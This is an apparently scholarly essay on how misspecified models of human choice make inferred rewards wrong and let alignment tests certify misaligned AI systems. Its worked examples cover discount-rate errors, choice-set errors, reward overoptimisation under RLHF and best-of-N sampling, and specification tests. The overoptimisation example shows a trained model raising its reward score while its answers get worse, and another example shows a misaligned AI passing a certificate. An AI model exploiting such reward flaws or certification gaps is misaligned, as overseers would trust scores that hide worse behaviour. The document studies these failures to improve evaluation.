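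The tester can recover the full ranking of policies only if the assumed model has no error other than a wrong value of $\beta$. For the causal entropy model, the only error allowed is likewise a wrong weight on the entropy bonus. Even this error matters if the certificate uses a fixed tolerance. If the true $\beta$ is 1 and the tester assumes 2, every inferred difference in reward is half its real size, so a shortfall of 1 looks like 0.5.

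### A slightly wrong discount rate

The 2023 paper also shows that none of these models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong model of the environment. That result requires the optimal policies to match exactly. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount rate to give similar policies, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that this is not guaranteed.

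For example, a person can skip a course and get a reward of 0, or take it and get −8 at first, because it is unpleasant, and 10 one step later. With a discount rate of 0.90, the course is worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1, so under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ they take it 73% of the time.

A tester who assumes a discount rate of 0.91 needs a cost $a$ and a payoff $b$ that satisfy $a + 0.91b = 1$. The values −8.1 and 10 do so and are nearly right, but −181 and 200 fit the behaviour equally well. At the person's real discount rate of 0.9, the second pair makes the course worth −181 + 180 = −1, so a system that relied on it would advise the person to skip the course.

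The two solutions differ by potential shaping, which moves reward earlier or later without changing how policies compare. Formally, shaping replaces $R(s,a,s')$ with

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount rate, $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ assigns any number to each state. The changes cancel at the discount rate $\gamma$ but not at any other.

To measure how wrong an inferred reward is, the 2024 paper uses a distance called STARC. It removes the parts of each reward that do not affect how policies compare, scales what remains to length 1, and takes half the Euclidean distance between the results. Two rewards are 0 apart if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 apart if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. A model $f$ is then $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

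1. If $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are at most $\epsilon$ apart.
2. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are at most $\epsilon$ apart.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce, $f$ can produce too.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

The theorem on discount rates applies to any behaviour model $f_\gamma$ that is defined for all reward functions and whose policy stays the same under potential shaping with $\gamma$. If the tester assumes $f_{\gamma_1}$ but people follow $f_{\gamma_2}$, and the two discount rates differ even slightly, then the tester's model is not $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5. This holds for any discount rate $\gamma_3$ used in the STARC distance, and in any environment with at least one state where the choice of action affects the next state. All three standard models meet the condition on shaping.

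The proof has two cases, because $\gamma_3$ must differ from $\gamma_1$ or $\gamma_2$. Suppose it differs from $\gamma_2$, the discount rate that people really use. Take a reward $R^\dagger$ that consists only of shaping with $\gamma_2$, such as $0.9x$ for starting the course and $-x$ for finishing it. People with the reward $R^\dagger$ behave the same as people with the reward $-R^\dagger$, because neither reward favours any policy at $\gamma_2$. But at $\gamma_3$ the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, so they are 1 apart. The tester sees the same policy whichever reward people have, and so infers the same reward, which must be at least 0.5 from one of the two. If $\gamma_3$ differs from $\gamma_1$ instead, the same construction with $\gamma_1$ gives two opposite rewards that lead to the same behaviour under the tester's model, which breaks condition 2.

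A similar theorem covers the environment model. Suppose people walk on a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome explains the same behaviour as −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal, since both average 1. If the tester wrongly believes that the grid is not slippery, or later applies the reward to a grid that is not, a step to the right is worth 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

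These theorems concern the worst case over all rewards, and a small error in the model causes this much damage only when the reward is very large. In the course example, an error of 0.01 in the discount rate reverses the advice only if the inferred payoff exceeds 100. If the tester knows that payoffs are at most 10, the value of the course is off by at most 0.1. On the grid, if people slipped only 1% of the time, the misleading reward would have to assign 199 to a slip. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of rewards might avoid the problem, but the tester then has to be sure that the true reward is in the restricted set.

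The 2024 paper also proves that no continuous behaviour model is robust to small changes in the observed policy. Someone who picks one option 50.1% of the time is almost indifferent, so a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. This is less worrying for a certificate with a fixed tolerance, because the person would barely notice the difference between the options. The STARC distance still counts the reversal as the largest possible error, because it ignores the size of rewards.

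### When the error is bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that the tester knows the reward except for some parameters $\theta$, which the data would identify uniquely if the behaviour model were correct, and that the tester estimates $\theta$ by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the behaviour model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the estimate $\tilde\theta$ and the true $\theta^*$.

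Their first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, a nearly correct model of behaviour can still produce a large error in the inferred reward. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a person whose policy is arbitrarily close to that model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameter $\theta$ is more than half the largest possible. In one example, actions and $\theta$ both lie between 0 and 1, and higher values of $\theta$ make higher actions more rewarding. The tester sees a single action, 1, and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. But the person might have a $\theta$ near 0 and overrate actions in a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. If the interval is narrow enough, the person's policy hardly differs from the assumed one.

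This construction is adversarial because it places the person's quirks exactly where the observed actions are. A person with such quirks would almost never act inside those intervals, so a fresh dataset would almost certainly reveal a $\theta$ near 0. Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

Their second theorem assumes that both policies are strongly log-concave in $\theta$. This means that the log-probability of each action curves downwards as $\theta$ changes, with a curvature of at least $c > 0$. Then

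$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $D$ is the divergence between the two policies at $\theta^*$, averaged over the states that the person visits.

With unlimited data, the bound follows from comparing average log-likelihoods. At $\theta^*$, the assumed model's average log-likelihood is lower than the true policy's by exactly $D$. Its maximum, at $\tilde\theta$, is no higher than the true policy's, so moving from $\tilde\theta$ to $\theta^*$ lowers it by at most $D$. Because of the curvature, the same move lowers it by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance between the two points. That squared distance is therefore at most $2D/c$.

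Hong and colleagues also bound $D$ for particular biases. When the assumed discount rate is wrong, the bound is proportional to the error in the rate, but it can be very loose. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound only guarantees that $D$ is at most 500. Their experiments are therefore more informative about realistic errors.

In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The person either underestimated that chance or discounted the future too heavily. The researchers estimated the goal's value, choosing from 64 values between 1 and 4. In the video game Lunar Lander, they estimated the position of the landing pad from 10,000 observations at a time, choosing from 32 positions. The simulated players misjudged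 the thrusters or had not finished learning the game. In both settings, the error in the reward rose less than proportionally with the divergence, and no small divergence led to a large error.

The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these players and treated it as the true human policy. The assumed model was a mixture of this network and a near-optimal player. As the network's share grew, the estimated position of the landing pad became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the test was favourable because the researchers improved the model by mixing in the policy they treated as true. A tester who refines a behaviour model from psychology does not have that policy to mix in.

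### Why the two conclusions are compatible

The theorems are consistent because they make different assumptions about the reward. In the course example, a cost of −8.1 with a payoff of 10, a cost of −181 with a payoff of 200, and every solution in between have exactly the same likelihood. The likelihood has no curvature in that direction, so $c$ is zero and the bound of Hong and colleagues does not apply. If the tester knows that the payoff is 10 and has to estimate only the cost, the likelihood is curved. The estimated cost is then −8.1 instead of −8, and the error shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount rate. All the experiments were of this kind, with one unknown number in a known range.

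Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. It can fail in simple cases, such as Hong and colleagues' example of a three-by-three grid where going up is the best action when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The two groups also measure error differently. Doubling every reward creates a large Euclidean error but does not change the ranking of policies. Changing the sign of every reward reverses the ranking, yet the Euclidean error is small if the rewards are tiny.

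Testers can reasonably expect a better behaviour model to give a better inferred reward if they are estimating only a few numbers, each of which clearly affects behaviour. They cannot rely on this when fitting a flexible reward, such as a neural network, unless they have another reason to rule out the extreme solutions.

### Options the person did not have

A tester can make a large error in modelling a person's behaviour without noticing. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study a tester who is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, larger pack in dull packaging. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both packs, it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and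 fewer peanuts.

Suppose the shopper notices the cheap pack on 20% of trips and buys it on nine out of ten of those trips, or 18% of all trips. A tester who applies the logistic rule to these purchases infers a reward difference of 1.5 in favour of the flashy pack, when the true difference is 2.2 in favour of the cheap one.

Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error in four gridworlds, where a person demonstrates a path and a robot infers how much the person dislikes lava and long journeys. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot given the person's real options. Each row of the table averages 24 randomly generated cases.

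| Could the person take the best path? | Options the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors were harmless. Some even helped, because a wrong assumption can happen to make the robot more confident in the true reward. But in the last row, regret reached 24.7 in one case. The worst inferences occur when the person picks the best of several bad paths and the robot assumes all the alternatives were better. The person then seems to have deliberately chosen the longest path with the most lava, so the robot concludes that they like long paths and lava.

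Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since a larger set is more likely to include something worse than what the person chose. This advice doesn't help in the peanut example, where the robot's mistake was to assume an option that the shopper had not noticed. Leaving out an option that the person did consider is at least easier to detect, because the tester knows the set is wrong as soon as the person chooses something outside it.

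### A short-sighted person

People also fail to plan ahead. Suppose a person can collect a reward of 1 nearby or walk six steps to a reward of 4, but plans only four steps ahead, so the distant reward doesn't affect their choice. If they follow the logistic rule within their horizon, they go for the nearby reward 73% of the time, as they would if the distant one were worth 0. A tester who knows the value of the nearby reward, ignores discounting and assumes that the person is noisily rational will infer that the distant reward is worth 0 and wrongly rank it below the nearby one.

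In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested errors like this one in simulations. They gave simulated people biases such as short planning horizons, optimism and an illusion of control, then inferred their rewards from their behaviour. Treating a biased person as noisily rational could produce worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

A bias in behaviour does not by itself make the reward harder to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, Chan and colleagues found that drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed more about their rewards than drivers who planned seven steps ahead, provided the tester knew the planning horizon. The three-step drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The seven-step drivers merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so their behaviour gave the tester almost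 no information.

The tester's model of the bias does not have to be exact either. In many of the simulations, assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality. This agrees with the experiments of Hong and colleagues, and the reason is similar. The tester had to choose from a short list of rewards, with 64 entries in the random environments, for example, which left little room for the extreme solutions that the theorems of Skalse and Abate rely on.

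### Good predictions and wrong rewards

Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* argues that predicting what people do next is not enough to show that an inferred reward is correct. The reward is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it directly, and the model is fitted only to predict behaviour. If the model is wrong, the variable labelled "reward" can take whatever values improve the predictions, even values that don't reflect what people want.

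Steinhardt gives the example of customers who prefer cold drinks on warm days, when the data do not include the temperature. The fitted model may attribute the preference to something else that varies with the weather, or it may move the utilities of the drinks closer together so that noise accounts for the variation. Suppose a customer picks the cold drink 95% of the time on warm days and 5% of the time on cool days, with equal numbers of each. A model without the temperature predicts the yearly sales correctly by giving both drinks the same reward, which implies that the customer is indifferent between them, although this is almost never true.

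Steinhardt proposes a stricter test: checking whether the inferred reward predicts behaviour across many situations, including ones that differ from the data. In the course example, if the payoff came one step later, the person would value the course at 0.1 and take it about 52% of the time. The solution −8.1 and 10 predicts 55%, but the solution −181 and 200 predicts that the person would almost never take it. A few observations with the later payoff would be enough to reject the second solution, which the original data could not distinguish from the first.

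This helps only with errors that affect choices the tester can observe. A tester can delay a payoff in an experiment, but often has no data on how people would act in the unfamiliar situations where a certificate matters most. Steinhardt acknowledges that it is unclear how to train a model to predict well in situations nobody has observed.

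## How a wrong model certifies a misaligned system

A wrong estimate does most damage when a tester turns it into a verdict. A reward-based test can certify a misaligned system however much data the tester collects, for three reasons:

1. The test checks a claim about pseudo-true values. With enough data, a fitted reward settles on the closest reward that the assumed model allows, so a hypothesis about "the reward" is really a hypothesis about that closest version.
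2. A misaligned system can satisfy the claim. Two different rewards can have the same closest version, and a system can do well by the closest version of people's reward but badly by the reward itself.
3. More data tells the tester whether the claim is true, but not whether it is the right claim.

How often a misaligned system is certified depends on what the certificate means. If it means "misalignment was not detected", the null hypothesis is that the system's fitted reward matches people's, which is true at the pseudo-true values. A test with a size of 5% therefore rejects the null 5% of the time, and the misaligned system is certified 95% of the time at any sample size. If the certificate means "misalignment larger than $\epsilon$ was rejected", the null hypothesis is that misalignment is larger than $\epsilon$. This is false at the pseudo-true values, so the probability of certifying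 the system rises towards 100% as the data accumulate.

The argument fails at the second step if the model is correct and the data identify its parameters, because the pseudo-true values are then the true values. The question is how a misaligned system could satisfy the claim when the model is wrong.

### Two AIs with the same fitted weight

In the caution example, people's reward for an amount of caution $x$ is $2x - x^2$, but the tester fits $\theta x$. With comparisons among caution levels 0, 0.5 and 1, $\theta$ converges to 0.994.

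Suppose the tester gives the same comparisons to two AIs that both choose by the logistic rule. The first AI shares people's reward. The second has a reward of $0.994x$, so more caution always increases its reward. The fitted weight converges to 0.994 for both. The first AI makes the same choices as people, so it gets the same weight as they do. The fit recovers the second AI's actual weight because the tester's model happens to be correct for it.

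The tester then compares each AI's weight with people's. The table shows how often the AI that always wants more caution gets a certificate, given the standard errors from the earlier section and a test size of 5%.

| Comparisons from people and from the AI | Certificate: no difference detected | Certificate: a difference of 0.1 or more rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 each | 95% | 48% |
| 20,000 each | 95% | 89% |
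| 40,000 each | 95% | 99.7% |

After the test, the developer lets the AI choose any amount of caution up to 2. An AI with people's reward would choose 1, which people value at 1. The AI whose reward always increases with caution chooses 2, which people value at 0. If the tester tolerates a shortfall of only 0.5, this shortfall of 1 makes the AI misaligned. Yet collecting four times as much data raised its chance of passing the stricter test from about 50% to nearly 100%.

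The two AIs behave differently on the tested levels. People prefer a level of 0.5 to 0 in 68% of comparisons and 1 to 0.5 in 56%, while the AI that always wants more caution prefers the higher level in 62% of comparisons for both pairs. The fitted weight does not capture this difference, but a tester could find it by comparing the choices pair by pair.

Testing a wider range does not solve the problem. With all five levels from 0 to 2, the pairs cancel out and people's fitted weight converges to 0. An AI with the opposite reward, $x^2 - 2x$, likes 0 and 2 best and 1 least, but its fitted weight also converges to 0, so it passes as easily as an aligned AI.

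A tester might instead use the fitted reward to score what each AI does. Under the fitted reward $0.994x$, an answer with a caution of 2 scores 1.99 and one with a caution of 1 scores 0.99. With a tolerance of 0.5, the AI that chooses 2 passes and the aligned AI that chooses 1 fails, so the wrong reward produces both a false certificate and a false alarm.

False alarms also arise when the tester examines people and the AI on different designs. Suppose people rated old drafts with few warnings, at levels 0, 0.5 and 1, but the tester asks an AI about newer drafts at levels 1, 1.5 and 2. An AI with exactly the same reward as people then gets a weight of −0.994. With only 100 comparisons from each side, a test for equal weights fails this aligned AI more than 99% of the time. The error can persist when the levels partly overlap. If the AI's levels are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, its weight converges to 0,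 and with 300 comparisons from each side the test fails it 98% of the time.

Using the same pairs in the same proportions for the AI and people removes this cause of false alarms, because identical choices then lead to identical weights. It does not prevent the false certificates above, where the pairs and proportions already matched. An aligned AI could still fail because it chooses more consistently than people do. If its rewards are four times as large as people's, its weight converges to 3.51 instead of 0.994, even though it ranks every answer as they do.

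### Choices that break the choice rule

Suleymanov's Luce Alignment Model mixes the user's Luce rule with the AI's own. In this model, an AI that satisfies IIA could be perfectly aligned, fully compliant or fully autonomous (ignoring the user). In the laboratory, the analyst can recognise an autonomous AI because its choices differ from the user's. In the field, the analyst sees only the AI's choices and cannot tell the three cases apart.

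Suppose a user gives three options weights of 3, 2 and 1, and an autonomous AI gives them weights of 1, 2 and 3. The AI picks the user's favourite a sixth of the time, when the user would pick it half the time, but its choices satisfy IIA on every menu. If it complied half the time, it would pick the favourite a third of the time, which is better for the user, but its choices would violate IIA. The violation measure $D$ is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is compliance, so it is largest at $\alpha = 1/2$ and zero at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. A tester who took the absence of violations as a good sign would therefore prefer the worse AI. Suleymanov's theorem does not support that reading, since it lists the three possibilities without establishing which one holds.

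The opposite error happens when an aligned AI treats near-duplicates as one option. Suppose a shop sells one coffee and one tea, each in two kinds of packaging. A user wants coffee 60% of the time and tea 40% of the time, and doesn't care about packaging. A perfectly aligned AI that shops for this user chooses as follows.

| Available | Each coffee pack | Each tea pack |
|---|---|---|
| Two coffees, two teas | 30% | 20% |
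| Two coffees, one tea | 30% | 40% |
| One coffee, two teas | 60% | 20% |
| One coffee, one tea | 60% | 40% |

The odds of choosing a given coffee pack over a given tea pack are 3 to 2 when all four packs are available, but 3 to 4 when one tea sells out. This change violates the model, so an analyst who trusts the model has to conclude that the AI has different preferences from the user and follows the user's preferences only some of the time.

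The model also reproduces every probability in the table to within one percentage point if one set of weights makes each coffee 100 times as attractive as each tea, the other set does the reverse, and the first set determines 60% of the choices. Replacing 100 with a larger number improves the fit further. The user and the AI both want coffee on some days and tea on others, but with field data, the analyst would report that they have opposite tastes and would be unable to say which of them likes coffee.

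Suleymanov's axioms could expose the error only in laboratory data. The paper gives no equivalent axioms for field data.

If the analyst observes the real user in the laboratory, the user's choices are identical to the AI's. The formula for compliance is $D/C$, and $C$ is twice $D$ when the two sets of choices are the same, so the formula gives a compliance of one half for an AI that copies its user perfectly. Four of the five axioms hold. Only the requirement that the user satisfies IIA fails, so an analyst who takes it for granted gets no warning. The analyst would at least find that the AI's "own" rule, which is what remains after subtracting the user's half, is identical to the user's.

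The axioms detect the error when the synthetic user obeys the Luce rule. If the user gives each coffee a weight of 3 and each tea a weight of 2, the ratio $D/C$ is 1 for some pairs of menus and 1.12 for others, but the model requires one constant value below 1.

### Optimising against the score

In these examples the system's preferences were fixed before the test. Developers often train the system on the same reward that the tester uses, or on one fitted to similar data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of how this can go wrong.

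A language model can give three answers to a prompt. The reward gives 60% weight to the probability that the answer is acceptable and 40% to a spurious feature that raters happened to reward.

| | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Acceptability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Spurious feature | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

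The reward looks reliable before training, when its correlation with acceptability is 0.88 across the model's answers. The correlation is this high because the model rarely gives the answer with the highest reward. A system that maximises the reward always gives that answer, so average acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

RLHF normally doesn't fully maximise reward, because it penalises moving away from the base model. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, it multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the reward, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. Gans reports only the two endpoints, but this formula also gives the cases between them.

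| Penalty $\lambda$ | Average reward | Probability of the rare answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.552 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 4% | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.619 | 7% | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 69% | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.640 | 100% | 0.400 |

Moderate training improves the answers because it mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Once the mediocre answers are gone, the reward can rise further only if the rare answer replaces the good ones.

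Suppose a tester scores the system with this reward and tolerates an average shortfall of 0.05 from the best possible score of 0.64. The untrained model falls short by 0.088 and fails. At $\lambda = 0.035$ the shortfall is 0.021, and the system rightly passes. At $\lambda = 0.005$ the shortfall is 0.006, so the system passes by a wider margin even though its answers are worse than before training. Testing a larger sample of its behaviour would confirm the pass.

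Training shifts probability toward the answers that the reward overrates. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compares a system trained on a fitted reward with one trained on the true reward. The error in the fitted reward multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\text{error}/\lambda}$, before rescaling. In Gans's example, the reward overrates the rare answer by 0.24 and underrates the good one by 0.28, a gap of 0.52. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that gap makes the odds of the rare answer against the good one about 180 times what the true reward would produce. Halving $\lambda$ squares that factor, to about 33,000.

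Selection has a similar effect without any training. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the developer generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. In Gans's example, average acceptability falls from 0.84 with four samples to 0.76 with 16 and 0.47 with 100. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the reward from best-of-$N$ on summarisation and safety tasks and found it close to the highest possible for a given departure from the base model. Three popular training methods, including DPO, did considerably worse. Because the comparison measures success by the reward itself, it shows how efficiently best-of-$N$ raises the reward, which is a benefit only if the reward is right.

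Developers sometimes average several reward models to reduce this problem. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging $n$ models shrinks the effect of errors that differ independently between models in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share. In the caution example, a hundred rewards of the form $\theta x$, fitted to separate samples of the levels 0, 0.5 and 1, would all be too high at a caution of 2, and so would their average. A tester therefore gains little by checking a system with a second reward model of the same form.

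### Valid guarantees about the wrong quantity

Some certificates do not assume any formula for how choices arise. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) certifies individual outputs of an AI model, such as answers to questions or X-ray reports. Someone first chooses a score that compares an output with a human reference, and a threshold above which the output counts as aligned. The method then selects new outputs that have no reference, so that on average at most a chosen share of the selected outputs fall short of the threshold.

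It works by comparing new outputs with a calibration set, for which references exist. A separate model predicts each output's score. If the calibration set has $n$ outputs, the p-value of a new output is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{n + 1},$$

where $k$ is the number of calibration outputs that fell short of the threshold even though their predicted score was at least as high as the new output's. With 499 calibration outputs and $k = 4$, the p-value is 0.01. A standard procedure for testing many hypotheses at once then sets the cut-off. With 500 new outputs and a permitted error share of 10%, it could certify 50 of them if all 50 had p-values of at most 0.01.

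The guarantee holds for any AI model and any predictor, even a bad one. It requires only that the new outputs and the calibration outputs are exchangeable, roughly like random draws from the same pool. But it applies only to alignment as measured by the chosen score. In the question-answering experiments, an answer counted as aligned if its ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, was at least 0.3. If the reference is "500 mg every six hours", the answer "5000 mg every six hours" scores 0.8 and counts as aligned. If the reference is "paracetamol", the answer "acetaminophen" scores 0, although it is the same drug.

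Gui and colleagues openly use "alignment" for whatever property the user chooses. A reader may mistake the 10% for the share of wrong answers. If a fifth of the answers that clear the threshold were wrong, a certified batch could contain 28% wrong answers and still meet the guarantee.

People also misunderstand how often a certificate is wrong once the tester has issued it. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) provides a clear example using simulated robots that learn from recorded episodes, some of which exceeded a safety budget. Haroon and Fleming use the Bradley-Terry model to fit a safety score to comparisons of short clips, then use the score to select episodes for training. They then check a random sample of 200 episodes, each labeled by whether it exceeded the budget. The certificate states that at most 25% of the selected episodes are unsafe, and the procedure is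 guaranteed to issue a false certificate at most 10% of the time.

This guarantee holds even if the score is wrong, because the labels do not come from the score. Haroon and Fleming confirmed this by redrawing the 200 episodes thousands of times for each task. Three of the tasks show how little we can infer from the guarantee about an individual certificate.

| Task | Draws that led to a certificate | Draws that led to a false certificate | Share of certificates that were false |
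|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |

The procedure issued a false certificate in less than 5% of draws on all three tasks, as guaranteed. But on PointGoal2 every certificate was false. The selected episodes never met the standard, so a draw produced a certificate only when its sample happened to look cleaner than the full data. A developer who could redraw the sample until it passed would need about 21 attempts on average.

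The share of certificates that are false is at most 10% divided by the certification rate, which is the probability of issuing a certificate. This limits the share to about 15% for PointGoal1 but sets no limit for PointGoal2. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting an estimated certification rate alongside the certificate. Their estimate was fairly accurate where certificates were common but too high where they were rare, which is where people most need it.

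Suppose developers submit 100 systems, of which 10 are aligned, to an alignment test with a size of 5% and a power of 80%. If the reward model is right, the test certifies about 8 aligned systems and 4.5 misaligned ones, so 36% of the certificates are false. Now suppose the reward model is wrong and 20 of the 90 misaligned systems score well under it. The test still certifies about 8 aligned systems, but it also certifies about 16 of those 20 and 3.5 of the other 70, so 71% of the certificates are false even though the stated size is still 5%.

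A certificate can be correct but cover the wrong thing. Haroon and Fleming certify the training data, not the behaviour of the robot trained on it. On the Swimmer task, 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, below the limit of 25%, but the trained policy had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. On PointGoal2, the procedure usually issued no certificate, yet the policy's cost was 20.8, within its budget of 25.

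### When an approximate model is good enough

A defender of these tests can reply that every reward model is an approximation and that many still lead to good decisions. This defense can hold when the misfit is small, when the system faces situations like those in the test, or when the decision depends only on a ranking that the model gets right.

How much a misfit matters depends on how large a true shortfall the tester will tolerate. Let $w$ be the gap between the largest and smallest values, across the available options, of people's reward minus the fitted reward. A system's true shortfall is then at most its fitted shortfall plus $w$. In the caution example, $w$ is 0.25 for caution levels from 0 to 1, so a tester who tolerates a true shortfall of 0.5 can safely certify any system with a fitted shortfall of up to 0.25 in that range. For levels from 0 to 2, $w$ is 2.24 and the fitted shortfall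 guarantees almost nothing. However, a tester who does not know people's reward does not know $w$ either.

A small average error is less reassuring, because training can concentrate on the few answers where the error is large. Monteiro Paes and colleagues bound the loss from training on the wrong reward by the typical error on the base model's answers, multiplied by a factor that depends on how strongly training follows the reward. In Gans's example, where the outcome lies between 0 and 1, this worst-case bound is 0.20 at $\lambda = 1$ and more than 20 million at $\lambda = 0.1$. The actual losses are 0.014 and 0.06, so an approximate reward does much better here than the bound suggests. But a developer cannot use the bound to predict when stronger training will start to do harm.

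If the developer limits the chatbot to a caution of at most 1, the AI that always wants more caution chooses 1, as people would want, so its certificate is correct for that chatbot. The restriction has to cover what people care about as well as what they ask. Gans considers a reward that combines several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with fixed weights. If the right weights change after training so that a different answer is best, a system that closely followed the old weights will do worse than one that uses the new weights to choose among the base model's answers.

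Haroon and Fleming's results are good evidence that a ranking can be enough. Their comparisons cover only totals over short clips, so many different scores for individual moments fit the data equally well. Averaging the safety scores over a whole episode cancels much of this ambiguity. The averages ranked episodes well on every task, with rank correlations with cost from −0.55 to −0.93. Policies trained on the selected episodes stayed within budget on 12 of 15 tasks, which matched a method that needs a safety label for every episode.

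The ranking was least reliable among the very highest scores, so Haroon and Fleming never select fewer than the top 15% of episodes when they try to certify. Training a system to maximise a reward has no such limit, and it moves the system towards the highest-scoring answers, which may be rare in the test data. A reward accurate enough to certify the original system may therefore not be accurate enough to certify the trained one.

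## Tests that can show the reward model is wrong

When a reward model is wrong, the choices used to fit it often contain evidence of the error. Economists look for such evidence with specification tests, whose null hypothesis is that the assumed model is correct. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that econometricians use "model" to mean a set of restrictions that data can falsify, while reinforcement learning researchers use it to mean a simulator to run. A Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of features is a logistic regression, so the economists' tests apply to it with little change. However, the tests were designed for regressions and markets, and their applications to the caution example are proposals.

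### Checking what the fit leaves over

In the caution example, people's reward for an amount of caution $x$ is $2x - x^2$, but the tester fits $\theta x$ to comparisons among the levels 0, 0.5 and 1. The tester then has three observed shares and one parameter. The tester can choose $\theta$ to match one share exactly, but the other two may not fit the model, which would show that it is wrong. Economists call such a model over-identified.

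Hansen (1982), in *Large Sample Properties of Generalized Method of Moments Estimators*, built a test on these leftover implications. The tester writes each implication as an average that should be zero, which here is the observed share for a pair minus the modelled share. The J-statistic measures how far the averages remain from zero at the best-fitting parameter:

$$J = \min_\theta\; n\, g(\theta)'\,\Sigma^{-1} g(\theta).$$

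Here $g$ is the list of averages, $\Sigma$ is their variance matrix and $n$ is the number of observations. If the model is correct and the sample is large, $J$ follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of implications minus the number of parameters. With two degrees of freedom, a 5% test rejects the model when $J$ exceeds 5.99.

If each pair is compared $m$ times, $J$ is approximately $m$ times the sum over pairs of $(p_k - q_k)^2/[q_k(1-q_k)]$, where $p_k$ is the share for pair $k$ and $q_k$ is the fitted probability. Using the true shares for $p_k$ gives the part of $J$ that comes from the wrong model.

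| Pair | People's choices | Fitted probability | Contribution to $J$ per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 over 0 | 67.9% | 62.2% | 0.0140 |
| 1 over 0.5 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 0.0151 |
| 1 over 0 | 73.1% | 73.0% | 0.0000 |

The contributions add up to 0.0291. A test with two degrees of freedom has 80% power when the systematic part of $J$ reaches 9.63. That takes about 330 comparisons of each pair, or about 1,000 in all. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the tester would find the error only 31% of the time.

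In the previous section, a tester with 10,000 comparisons from people had a nearly 50% chance of certifying an AI that always wants more caution. A J-test on those comparisons would almost certainly have rejected the straight-line reward model. The tester has to run the test on people's answers rather than the AI's choices, because the misaligned AI's reward really is a straight line and its choices would pass, while the choices of an AI that shares people's reward would fail.

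A wider design makes the error much easier to detect. When the design includes all five levels from 0 to 2, the fitted weight is zero, and about 16 comparisons of each of the ten pairs are enough to reject the model.

A reward model that scores text is usually a neural network with a huge number of parameters, and many datasets compare each pair of answers only once. The same idea still works on fresh data. If the model is correct, nothing the tester knows about a pair should indicate whether people will choose the first answer more or less often than the model predicts. The tester can therefore set some comparisons aside, group them by a feature such as length or topic, and compare the average choice in each group with the average prediction. If people choose the longer answer 68% of the time in some group and the model predicts 62%, detecting that gap with 80% power takes about 510 comparisons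 from the group. This check can miss errors that average out within every group the tester forms.

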